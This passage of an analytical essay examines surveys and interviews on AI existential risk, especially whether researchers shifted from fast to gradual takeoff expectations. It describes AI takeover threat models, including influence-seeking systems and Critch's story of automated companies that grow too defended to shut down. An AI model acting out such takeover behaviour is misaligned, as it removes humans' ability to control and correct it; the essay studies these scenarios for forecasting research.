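The weak step is matching scenarios to research fields. The quarter of the probability under "other" has no obvious field. War and misuse together averaged 26 per cent, so war alone was probably about 13 per cent, against 49 per cent for the three takeover scenarios. If cooperation prevents only war, it addresses roughly a quarter as much danger as alignment does. If it could also prevent one takeover in four, it would address another 12 points and its importance would nearly double. Partly for this reason, Clarke argued in a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that it would be more useful to compare specific plans.

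Riche conceded that a more precise model would help, but thought broad comparisons took so much less work that they were worth making for now. He also doubted that the takeover scenarios overlapped much with war and misuse. He then asked, more modestly, whether the survey showed that the main fields were all within a factor of ten of each other in importance. That claim is easier to defend, because the errors described here would probably change a share by a factor of two or three, not ten. But it covers only importance, and Riche noted that priorities also depend on how neglected a field is and how easy it is to make progress in it.

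### What the organisers would have changed

Clarke and colleagues wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and published a separate list of its limitations, including the overlap between scenarios and the lack of preregistration. They believed their main findings held despite these problems. Schuett told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and to treat them only as an indication of which scenarios people found plausible.

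Clarke's main recommendation was to ask more open questions. For example, respondents could have described in their own words what they expected to have caused a catastrophe, as well as giving probabilities. The organisers had avoided such questions because numbers are easier to analyse, but they still had to rewrite their conclusions after readers found the first version flawed. Clarke also thought they should have considered interviews, which let the interviewer check that both people mean the same thing and improve a bad question after the first few conversations. The field had so few researchers that interviewing a large part of them might have taken less time than perfecting a survey. Another possibility was the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own.

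The researcher from Rethink Priorities agreed that interviews and open questions have advantages but warned against putting too many open questions in a survey. Open questions take much longer to answer, and the people who get bored or annoyed and give up may differ from those who finish. Running interviews as a separate study, before or after the survey, would avoid this.

Interviews have problems too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a later project, used loosely structured interviews to find out what people in the field thought. According to its write-up, the interviewer's framing of the questions probably influenced the answers, and everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. The write-up is one person's interpretation of the conversations, most of which took place one to four months before it was written.

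## Does the scenario survey show a move towards gradual takeoff?

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 69 per cent of respondents (about 52 people, if all 75 answered) said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. In this scenario, a single AI quickly overtakes everybody else. The lower estimates do not necessarily mean that most researchers had given up on a fast takeoff and now expected a gradual one.

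The averages also seem to support a move towards gradual takeoff. "Superintelligence" had a mean of 16 per cent, while the influence-seeking and easy-to-measure-goals scenarios, which people usually read as gradual, together had 34 per cent. Scott Alexander, who had seen the full paper, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that concerns had "diversified a lot over the past few years", and Garfinkel had formed a similar impression of the field before the results came out. The 69 per cent also counts against the idea that opinion had shifted only because newcomers arrived with different views, since respondents were comparing their present opinion with their own earlier one.

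Many respondents had therefore probably changed their minds about something, but it is much less clear that they had changed their minds about takeoff. Clarke and colleagues did not publish how far the estimates had fallen, so a fall from 50 per cent to 10 counts the same as a fall from 12 to 10. They also did not publish how many of the other 31 per cent had raised their estimates and how many had left them unchanged. The starting points differ too, since "the first year" could be 2005 for one person and 2019 for another.

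The averages are even weaker evidence of a move, because they come from a single date. They are also very close to an even split over the six options, which would give 17% to "Superintelligence" and 33% to the two gradual-looking scenarios combined.

### Fearing a fast takeoff and expecting one

In the replies to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues explained that they only wanted to know, "if something goes wrong, what do respondents think that was?" They did not ask how likely a fast takeoff was. A respondent could think a fast takeoff is unlikely and still expect it to be the cause if there is a catastrophe.

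The table below shows two hypothetical researchers. A expects a gradual takeoff but thinks a fast one would be extremely dangerous. B expects a fast takeoff but thinks a careful laboratory far ahead of its rivals could probably manage it safely, whereas years of competition would weaken everyone's precautions.

| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 20% | 60% |
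| Chance of a gradual takeoff | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if takeoff is gradual | 5% | 30% |
| Risk from a fast takeoff | 10 points | 6 points |
| Risk from a gradual takeoff | 4 points | 12 points |
| Total risk | 14% | 18% |
| **Share of the risk that is fast** | **71%** | **33%** |

A gives fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance, and catastrophe a 50 per cent chance if takeoff is fast, so fast takeoff accounts for 10 of A's 14 percentage points of total risk. For B the chances are 60 per cent and 10 per cent, so fast takeoff accounts for 6 of 18 points. The scenario survey asked for something like the share of risk that comes from fast takeoff, and on that measure A looks like the believer in fast takeoff, even though B thinks it more likely.

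If A adopted B's opinions, A's probability of a fast takeoff would triple, but the share of the risk that comes from a fast takeoff would fall by more than half. The absolute risk from a fast takeoff would also fall, from 10 percentage points to 6. A would then truthfully report having lowered their estimate for the fast scenario and be counted among the 69 per cent.

The bottom row comes from multiplying the odds of a fast takeoff, from the top row, by how dangerous a fast takeoff is relative to a gradual one. A puts the odds of a fast takeoff at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and thinks it ten times as dangerous, so the odds that a catastrophe came from a fast takeoff are 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71 per cent. B puts the odds at 1.5 and thinks a fast takeoff one-third as dangerous, which gives 0.5 to 1, or 33 per cent.

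The same calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a respondent gave the survey's average answers, 16 points to "Superintelligence" and 34 to the two gradual-looking scenarios, and assume for now that those labels correspond to takeoff speeds. These answers are consistent with three different estimates of how likely a fast takeoff is: about 32 per cent if the respondent thinks fast and gradual takeoffs are equally dangerous, 9 per cent if they think a fast one is five times as dangerous, and 59 per cent if they think it is one-third as dangerous.

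Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that the problems he described are worse when progress is relatively fast, and called fast takeoff a potential "key risk factor". Most people who worried about takeover probably agreed, since a fast takeoff leaves less time to notice and fix mistakes. If so, they thought a fast takeoff was less likely than their answers suggest. This slightly strengthens the case that researchers in 2020 expected a gradual takeoff, but it does not show that they expected anything different a few years earlier.

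### What else could have lowered the estimates

A scenario's share of the risk can also fall because researchers raise their estimates of other risks. Suppose a researcher thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from a fast takeoff and a 5 per cent chance of one from anything else. After reading about influence-seeking systems, AI-related war and engineered pandemics, the researcher raises the second figure to 20 per cent. The fast scenario now accounts for 5 points out of 25, so its share has dropped from 50 per cent to 20, although the researcher thinks it just as likely as before.

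This may have happened often, because most of the other scenarios had been prominent for only a few years. Anyone who joined the field earlier had only one well-developed scenario of AI catastrophe, so they could hardly avoid giving it a large share.

The 69 per cent may not refer to shares. Clarke and colleagues wrote that respondents had lowered "their probability estimate", which could mean the scenario's share of the risk or the absolute chance of it happening. The survey's other figures for the scenarios are shares, so this one probably refers to shares too. But if respondents meant the absolute chance, their estimates could have fallen without any change in their views on takeoff.

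Clarke and colleagues suggested that respondents might have come to think other scenarios relatively more likely to happen before the "Superintelligence" scenario, without necessarily finding a fast takeoff, or the scenario's other premises, any less plausible. For example, suppose a researcher thinks the scenario has a 10 per cent chance of happening if nothing else destroys civilisation first. If the researcher later decides there is a 30 per cent chance that something else will, the absolute chance of the scenario falls to 7 per cent, even though the researcher's view of how fast takeoff would be has not changed.

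The scenario requires much more than a fast takeoff, so someone can come to think it less likely without changing their view on speed. Suppose someone gives a 40 per cent chance to a sudden jump in capability, a 50 per cent chance that one AI would then be far ahead of the rest, and a 50 per cent chance that this AI would have hostile goals. Multiplying these gives the scenario a 10 per cent chance. If Garfinkel's argument about aeroplane windows persuades this person that engineers will usually get an AI's goals roughly right, they might lower the last figure to 25 per cent. That would halve the total to 5 per cent while leaving the chance of a sudden jump at 40 per cent.

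Other respondents may have feared the same thing throughout and only changed what they called it. Carlsmith mentions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that several writers, including Garfinkel and Ngo, thought the arguments for AI risk had drifted over time, though Ngo had since changed his mind. Carlsmith saw some drift himself, but for him and various people he knew, the basic argument had stayed much the same. It held that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and that if their objectives were bad they might have reason to take power from humans. He did not think this argument needed a sudden takeoff. Before 2019, someone with this view would have had to call the danger "Superintelligence", because no other label was available. After Christiano described systems that learn to seek influence, the same person could have moved most of their points to that scenario,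 which better described what they had believed all along.

A majority like this would also be expected in any year, because people often join a field after one argument makes a strong impression on them, so their estimate for that scenario may be highest when they arrive. Suppose every newcomer gives "Superintelligence" 40 per cent and settles at 15 after two years. If newcomers arrive at a steady rate and nobody leaves, the average slowly falls as veterans accumulate. If people also leave at a steady rate, the average stays the same, yet in every year most members can truthfully report that they have lowered their estimate.

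The 69 per cent figure is weak evidence that researchers moved towards expecting a gradual takeoff. It would probably have been lower if none of them had, but a majority could easily have lowered their estimates even if the field's views on speed had stayed the same.

### Scenarios and speeds

The calculations so far assume that "Superintelligence" means a fast takeoff and that Christiano's two scenarios mean a gradual one. A more careful classification separates takeover scenarios by speed (whether capabilities suddenly jump far ahead of past trends), by whether one AI or many take over, and by what goes wrong with the AI's goals. In outer misalignment, developers train an AI on an objective that does not capture what they want, and the AI learns that objective. In inner misalignment, the AI learns a different goal during training, whatever objective its developers chose.

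On this classification, the "Superintelligence" scenario is a fast takeover by a single AI, which may have outer or inner misalignment. Christiano's two scenarios are gradual takeovers by many AIs, with outer misalignment in the easy-to-measure goals scenario and inner misalignment in the influence-seeking one. The survey's three takeover options therefore left out fast takeovers by many AIs and gradual takeovers by one, although people had described both.

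Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, told a slow and a fast version of the same story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the slow version, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and flood the world with cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and hardly anybody can show that consumers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

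In Critch's fast version, which he called a flash economy, on day 1 a company releases free software that can negotiate deals by itself. Dozens of automated organisations are using it by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. During the second year, three of these automated organisations cover the Earth with factories, after agreeing to divide up the planet to avoid fighting over it. This takeoff is extremely fast, but just slow enough for several systems to take part.

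Critch asked readers not to concentrate on speed. He thought competition to produce more drove both versions, and could have the same result whichever company automated first and however quickly. He wrote after the survey had closed, but some respondents may have imagined similar stories. They could not have put a flash economy under "Superintelligence", which required a single AI. They might have chosen easy-to-measure goals, since an organisation that maximises production is pursuing something easy to measure, or they might have chosen "other". If they chose easy-to-measure goals, a fear of fast takeoff would have been counted in the 34 per cent that looks gradual.

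The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could win even in what he called a soft takeoff, in which AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of the others in the industrial age could have conquered the world. At the faster speed, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology. An AI that pulled ahead this way would look much like the one in "Superintelligence", except that it would take over a world that AI had already transformed.

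Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. DSA, or decisive strategic advantage, means being strong enough to dominate the world completely. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further from each other as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leading project also gets most of its ideas from public research, which helps its rivals equally, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo now thought this made it much harder for one project to win when many share in the progress. He still thought that a corporation doing about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to win.

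By then he found "maybe a version of" Christiano's influence-seeking scenario most plausible. His argument had assumed a gradual takeoff both before and after the correction, so his mistake was about who would win, not about the speed of takeoff. A survey respondent who made the same correction might have moved points from "Superintelligence" to influence-seeking, which would have looked like a move towards gradual takeoff.

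The table shows how these scenarios compare and where a respondent could reasonably have put each one.

| Scenario | Speed | AIs in control | Misalignment | Possible survey options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | Fast | One | Outer or inner | "Superintelligence" |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Easy-to-measure goals, other |
| Slow version of Critch's story | Gradual | Many | Outer | Easy-to-measure goals, other |
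| Easy-to-measure goals | Gradual | Many | Outer | Easy-to-measure goals |
| Influence-seeking | Gradual | Many | Inner | Influence-seeking |
| Kokotajlo's single winner | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | "Superintelligence", other |

A modest amount of this sorting would change the comparison a lot. If 4 of the 16 points for "Superintelligence" came from people imagining a gradual takeoff with one winner, and 8 of the other 34 came from people imagining a fast takeoff with many AIs, the real split would be 30 points for gradual takeoff and 20 for fast. The ratio of gradual to fast would fall from about 2:1 to 3:2.

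Even Christiano's own scenarios do not strictly need a gradual takeoff, since he thought the same problems could arise inside a single laboratory. A respondent who shared that view and feared that a single AI would learn the wrong goal in training and take over within weeks might have chosen influence-seeking, because that scenario matched the cause. Another respondent with the same fear might have chosen "Superintelligence" because there was only one AI.

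The survey's wording did little to prevent this. Of the five descriptions, only the one for "Superintelligence" mentions speed, with the word "quickly". The influence-seeking option mentions several AIs that fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, but not how long they take to become so. The war option doesn't specify a speed either. In one of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. He thought wars like this could happen in a fast takeoff or a slow one. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50 per cent between them, so about half of the probability was on war, misuse and "other", which have no particular speed.

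"Quickly" is not very precise either. Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled takeoff, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that it would be far beyond human ability within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. People had called this kind of takeoff "slow", a name Davidson disliked. A respondent who expected one AI to win at the end of those four years could fairly have called that quick and chosen "Superintelligence" while expecting a gradual takeoff.

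### Remembering an old opinion

The 69 per cent figure also depends on respondents' memory. Clarke and colleagues had no record of what respondents believed in their first year, so they asked them. People are not very good at recalling past beliefs, and tend to infer them from what they think now and their general idea of how they have changed.

Errors of memory could bias this figure in either direction. People who assume that their opinions are stable may forget that they changed their minds, which would make 69 per cent too low. But AI safety researchers had also been telling one another that the field had moved on from *Superintelligence*. Respondents who believed this might have remembered their earlier views as more dramatic than they were, especially if they had never put those views into numbers. That would make the figure too high. It is impossible to tell from the survey which error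 was larger. A better method would be to ask the same people every year or two and compare their answers.

It would also help to ask about takeoff separately. One reader who replied to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was already designing a questionnaire that did so. Respondents would judge individual features of the future, such as the speed of takeoff and the kind of technology behind the AI, rather than complete scenarios. A mapping tool would then combine these features into scenarios, but without respondents' rankings to narrow them down, there were tens of millions of possible combinations.

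## What did researchers say when asked about takeoff speed directly?

In 2019, a year before the scenario survey, AI Impacts interviewed five people who were fairly optimistic about advanced AI, and most of them leaned towards expecting a gradual takeoff. The interviews help explain why someone might expect one, but they are poor evidence of how many researchers did, because the interviewers had sought out optimists. Later surveys reached far more people, but many respondents did not work on AI safety, and the questions did not always separate a fast takeoff from a gradual one.

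### The interviews of 2019

The five interviewees were Christiano, Shah, Hanson, Adam Gleave (then a doctoral student at CHAI), and Ernest Davis (a computer scientist at New York University). The interviewers mainly wanted to know whether it was worth putting significant effort into reducing the risks of advanced AI. Shah raised takeoff speed himself, and the interviewers put it to Gleave as one of two standard points of disagreement.

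Bergal (2020), one of the interviewers, wrote in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five interviewees "seemed to believe in non-discontinuous takeoff", meaning that they expected no sudden jump. Shah summarised four of the interviews, including his own but not Davis's, in his Alignment Newsletter, and wrote that those four interviewees "find discontinuities relatively unlikely".

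Support for Bergal's claim varies by person. In a note, Bergal quoted Shah, Gleave and Hanson on speed, but only linked to a 2018 post by Christiano and included nothing from Davis. Davis was an outsider to AI safety. Long (2019), who interviewed him, explained that AI Impacts had approached him for his expertise in AI and because he had written a critical review of *Superintelligence*. *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) covers topics including his disagreements with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Hanson was also an outside critic, which leaves Christiano, Shah and Gleave as the AI safety researchers whose views on speed are on record here.

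Rohin Shah gave the clearest answer in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), where he called gradual takeoff his biggest reason for optimism. He argued that if AI improves gradually, it will probably fail in small ways before it fails catastrophically, and people will learn from the small failures. He pictured an AI twice as capable as a human, followed by one three times as capable, then four. He would be frightened by an AI that went from below human level to far above it within a week. In that case he put the chance of doom at about 70 per cent, though he trusted this figure less than his others because he could hardly imagine such a world.

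Shah gave no probability for a fast takeoff, but his other answers imply an upper limit. He thought there was roughly a 90 per cent chance that things would go well even without extra safety work by people like him, which leaves 10 per cent for a catastrophe. If 70 per cent of fast takeoffs would end in catastrophe, the chance of a fast takeoff is at most 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 per cent, because a higher chance would put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Shah first answered "80 to 90%", and using 80 per cent would raise the limit to 29 per cent. Since he came up with all these numbers on the spot, it is safer to conclude that he thought a fast takeoff had less than a one-in-three chance.

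Even this view was not very firm. Shah said that MIRI apparently still believed in fast takeoff, and that he had no clear picture of its reasons but expected them to move him towards its view. But someone who expects an argument to raise their estimate already has some reason to raise it.

Hanson was more dismissive of a fast takeoff. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that the scenario he and Yudkowsky had argued about was possible, but that Yudkowsky and many others overestimated its probability. He argued that innovation usually comes in many small pieces rather than a few large "lumps". In every academic field, for example, the most-cited papers collect only a small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 also rose fairly smoothly, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the improvement. He accepted that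 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but thought that computing had produced lumps of that size for 70 years.

Hanson thought lumpiness also determined whether anyone should work on AI safety yet. If advanced AI will appear all at once, at a random moment, after an average wait of 200 years, the chance that it appears next year is one in 200, which might be high enough to justify preparing now. If it will instead come from many small advances, its arrival date is much more predictable, and people who are only a small part of the way there can safely wait. Hanson thought advanced AI was at least a century away, so although he agreed with Christiano about jumps, he disagreed with him about whether the work was urgent.

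Years later, Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a fast takeoff would end the world, according to Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. This figure combines the chance of a fast takeoff with the chance that it would be fatal, so it does not show how likely he thought a fast takeoff was. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a fast takeoff and a 5 per cent chance that it would be fatal give a combined chance of half a per cent.

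Hanson also said in 2019 that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the sudden scenario over time. This fits Garfinkel's impression and the later survey by Clarke and colleagues, in which 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". But Hanson had argued against the scenario for over a decade, so people who had come to agree with him may have been especially likely to tell him.

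### Gleave's answer and its summary

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave said he did not expect a sudden jump. But he would not have been very surprised by exponential growth at a very high rate, and he called a fast takeoff in that sense plausible. He leaned only "slightly more" towards a slow takeoff.

Gleave was using Christiano's economic test, which he remembered as whether output would double in six months before it doubled in 24. He warned that he was probably mangling it, and he did leave out the requirement that the longer doubling finish before the shorter one begins. Even so, he clearly thought AI could transform the economy extremely quickly without any single system leaping ahead of its predecessors.

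Gleave considered several ways a jump might happen. A single brilliant insight seemed unlikely to him, because AI had progressed by accumulating tricks and computing power. A sudden large increase in computing power also seemed unlikely, because rich organisations were already spending heavily on it, but it could happen if AI went out of fashion for some years while computers kept improving, and funding then returned. He thought the strongest case for a jump was that systems sometimes improve abruptly during training, but he expected developers to have trained almost equally capable systems beforehand. Finally, many narrow systems together might be much more powerful than half of them. He found that "a bit unlikely", since people could fill in for the missing parts, but more plausible than some of the other scenarios.

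AI Impacts (2019) wrote in its summary of *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave* that Gleave thought discontinuous progress was "extremely unlikely". After AI Impacts posted the summary on a forum, a reader asked whether Gleave had really said so, because the transcript had given them the impression that he was less confident. The reader quoted Gleave saying that he did not see much reason for progress to be discontinuous and did not expect a sudden jump.

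The reader had a point, because a person might say "I don't expect it" about anything from a 2 per cent chance to a 40 per cent chance, but few people would call a 20 per cent chance extremely unlikely. Gleave may have held the stronger view, since he objected to every route he discussed and had given AI Impacts permission to publish. Still, the phrase came from the summary's writer, and it remained on AI Impacts' wiki. Shah's summary of the same interview in the Alignment Newsletter was milder and closer to the transcript. Shah wrote only that Gleave did not see much reason to expect discontinuous progress.

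According to the summaries, one researcher was nearly certain there would be no jump, and five believed there would be none. In the transcripts, however, researchers thought a jump was less likely than not, and one of them also thought growth might be fast enough to fail Christiano's test.

### Why optimists would agree with one another

The interviewers set out to document the arguments of relatively hopeful people, not to interview a representative sample. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, called the series an "AI optimism project". Belief in gradual takeoff is one of the main reasons people are hopeful, as Shah's interview shows, so the optimists they chose mostly expected a gradual takeoff.

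This effect could be strong. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 50 of whom expect a fast takeoff and 50 a gradual one. Five of the first group and 20 of the second are optimists. If an interviewer picks five of the 25 optimists at random, there is about a 29 per cent chance that all five will expect a gradual takeoff, compared with about 3 per cent if the interviewer picks five people at random from the whole field.

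In the 2020 post, Bergal described the expectation of gradual development as a major reason optimists and pessimists disagreed, and noted that much of the optimists' reasoning was not especially technical. The optimists argued that AI would progress through many small advances and that researchers would properly fix broken systems instead of just patching them. Bergal thought economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge such claims. If so, even a representative poll of safety researchers would have collected opinions on a subject outside their expertise.

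### Who still expected a fast takeoff

The best-known believers in fast takeoff were at MIRI. Bergal had the impression that MIRI researchers generally thought human-level AI would be developed quickly and possibly discontinuously, and that companies would patch over problems and redeploy their systems. Christiano told AI Impacts that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's intuitions about how hard the problem was, or even understood where those intuitions came from. In his experience, most people who had tried to understand both sides ended up understanding only one.

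At least one very influential person, Yudkowsky, had not changed his mind by late 2021. In a discussion with Christiano, he went through Christiano's 2018 post point by point and rejected most of its argument. For example, he objected to Christiano's slogan that slower takeoff means faster progress. Christiano meant that in a gradual takeoff, AI would already be changing the world well before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further in the future.

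Both claims can be true. Suppose a gradualist expects AI to transform the economy in 2040 and become superintelligent in 2045, while someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks both will happen in 2030. The gradualist expects the transformation to come five years before superintelligence rather than at the same time, but still ten years later than the other person does.

Later in the discussion, Bensinger said he was confused by the gradualists' use of history. He asked them to suppose that some undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as a person without huge computing power. He said that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see how the claim that most innovations have a low impact was relevant.

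This is a serious objection to Hanson's argument from locomotives and citations. Hanson could answer that past innovations also depended on facts about the physical world, and that those facts rarely allowed one discovery to do so much. The history would then be a reason to think such an algorithm improbable, though not impossible. How much weight this history deserves depends on how similar intelligence is to other technologies, which the two sides also disagreed about.

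The discussion shows that informed people still disagreed after the scenario survey, but not how many were on each side. Yudkowsky and Christiano were much more prominent than most researchers, and a long public argument between two people can make a field look evenly divided when it is not.

### What machine learning researchers answered

AI Impacts has also surveyed people who publish at major machine learning conferences, most of whom do not specialise in safety. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023 to the same questions about an "intelligence explosion". They asked respondents to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed and to say what would happen next. They defined the term as unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

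In one question they set out an argument. If AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents chose a range for how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In other questions, Grace and colleagues asked about the chance of explosive technological progress, and of AI becoming vastly better than humans, within a certain number of years. Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each survey, and these were the medians:

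| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The first answer doesn't imply an even chance of a fast takeoff, because the argument involves a feedback loop lasting up to five years, with no mention of a jump. Christiano himself could have called it likely while expecting a gradual takeoff.

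The 10 per cent figure is more useful. A fast takeoff would make AI vastly better than humans well within two years, so a consistent respondent who gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance could not have given a fast takeoff a higher one. From 2016 onwards, therefore, the median machine learning researcher seems to have thought a fast takeoff unlikely.

This limit is only rough, because the respondents as a group were not very consistent. In the same 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do all tasks and others when they would be able to do all occupations. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the occupations.

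The medians for what would happen after machines could do every task also stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for such machines moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Respondents apparently came to expect advanced AI sooner, but not a different kind of takeoff. Some change could still be hidden, because a median that fell from 59 to 42 per cent, for instance, would stay in the same range for the first question, and people tend to give round numbers like 10 and 20.

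None of this shows whether or how safety researchers' views changed. Most machine learning researchers had probably never based their view of AI on *Superintelligence*, so they had no need to move away from it.

### Rating speed and danger separately

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the US National Intelligence University, came closer to asking specialists about takeoff itself. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, they asked respondents to rate 47 possible features of the future, including four kinds of takeoff, on how likely each was and how much it would affect society and security if it happened. The table gives the average ratings out of 100.

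| Kind of takeoff | Length | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or longer | 33 | 20 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | Months to less than a decade | 55 | 60 |
| Moderate, competitive | Many months to less than a decade | 55 | 50 |
| Fast | Minutes to days | 45 | 88 |

In both moderate kinds of takeoff, AI develops rapidly but without a sharp discontinuity. In the competitive kind, governments and companies anticipate the changes and pursue them for advantage, while in the uncontrolled kind the changes take society by surprise.

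Kilian and colleagues used "slow" in roughly Bostrom's sense, so what Christiano called "slow" belongs under their "moderate". On that reading, the respondents thought a gradual takeoff somewhat more likely than a fast one, by 55 to 45, though a reader who looked only at the labels could conclude that they thought a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one. The comparison is not exact, because "moderate" here includes takeoffs lasting months, and many writers would call a takeoff of a few months fast.

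The ratings also can't be read as shares of 100, because respondents judged each possibility separately and the four likelihoods add up to 188. It would be wrong to report that specialists gave fast takeoff a 45 per cent chance. The ratings show how respondents ranked the four kinds and that the gaps between them were modest.

The study is valuable because it separated likelihood from impact. Respondents rated fast takeoff third for likelihood, behind both moderate kinds, but gave it the highest impact rating of all 47 features. Multiplying the two ratings gives a crude measure of how much each kind contributes to the total danger: about 40 for fast takeoff, 33 and 28 for the moderate kinds, and 7 for slow takeoff. This group might therefore have given fast takeoff the largest share on a conditional question like the scenario survey's.

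The multiplication is only an illustration. There were 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, partly because many people found impact hard to judge. The impact ratings were also not estimates of existential catastrophe. Kilian and colleagues approached safety teams at AI companies including DeepMind and OpenAI, machine learning researchers, and defence and intelligence analysts, and also recruited through online alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. Some respondents reported only a basic knowledge of AI safety, and their ratings varied much more than the others'.

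Respondents who thought advanced AI was more than 40 years away tended to rate a fast takeoff as less likely. They also doubted the old scenario's idea of a lone AI project, giving development by a single laboratory or government programme a likelihood of 38, compared with 66 for "multipolar" development, with several leading companies in several countries.

Kilian and colleagues described a declining belief that a fast takeoff was the most probable kind, and wrote that its rating was lower than they had expected. However, they ran their survey only once and had no earlier answers to the same questions, so they inferred the decline by comparing their results with earlier surveys and with the literature on AI risk. Their ratings are reasonable evidence that a mixed group of specialists in 2022 leaned slightly towards a gradual takeoff, but not that the same people would have answered differently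 in 2017.

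## How likely did researchers think an AI catastrophe was in May 2021?

The risk poll had two questions about the chance that AI would leave the future drastically worse, and the median answers were 20 and 30 per cent. Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent the questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their answers ran from about 2 per cent to 98 per cent, and their comments show that they had different events in mind.

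### The argument that led to the poll

The poll began as an argument about an estimate in Carlsmith's (2021) *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. To reach this figure, he split the case into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. One step was that there would be strong incentives to build highly capable AI agents, and another was that safe agents would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to use.

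A product of six probabilities is very sensitive to small differences in each. Someone who assigns every step a probability of 80 per cent gets an overall probability of 26 per cent, while someone who assigns 60 per cent gets 5 per cent.

Carlsmith posted the draft on 28 April 2021. Two days later, Bensinger objected that its estimate of 5 per cent meant being 95 per cent confident that there would be no such disaster, which he called "an awful lot of confidence". He suspected the "multiple stages fallacy", in which people break a claim into many steps, give each step a slightly low probability, and overlook other ways for the claim to come true. Carlsmith answered that without such steps, people can fail to notice how much a claim requires. He had tried to think of catastrophes that would bypass his steps, and did not believe they made up more than about half of the risk.

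Bensinger's larger complaint was that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, kept publishing lower risk estimates than specialists held. He thought they did this because low estimates sound sober rather than alarmist. His main example was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which in 2017 put the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1 to 10 per cent.

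Bensinger, by contrast, repeated a prediction he had written in September 2017, based on private correspondence with researchers. He had expected at least 80 per cent of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind to see a more than 10 per cent chance that researchers would fail to solve one or more technical safety problems and that the future would permanently lose a drastic amount of its value as a result. If he was right, most of them put the risk above the top of the 80,000 Hours range.

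In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that the prediction was in some tension with what he had heard from researchers outside MIRI. The public estimates he could think of were also lower, such as Ord's 10 per cent by 2100, and he was interested in seeing more public data. Rohin Shah offered to bet against the prediction if the two of them could agree on who counted as an AI safety researcher. He also doubted that it had been true in 2017. Bensinger emailed Shah about it, and the poll went out on 3 May, three days after the original objection.

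A year later, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. This brought him closer to Bensinger's view.

### The two questions

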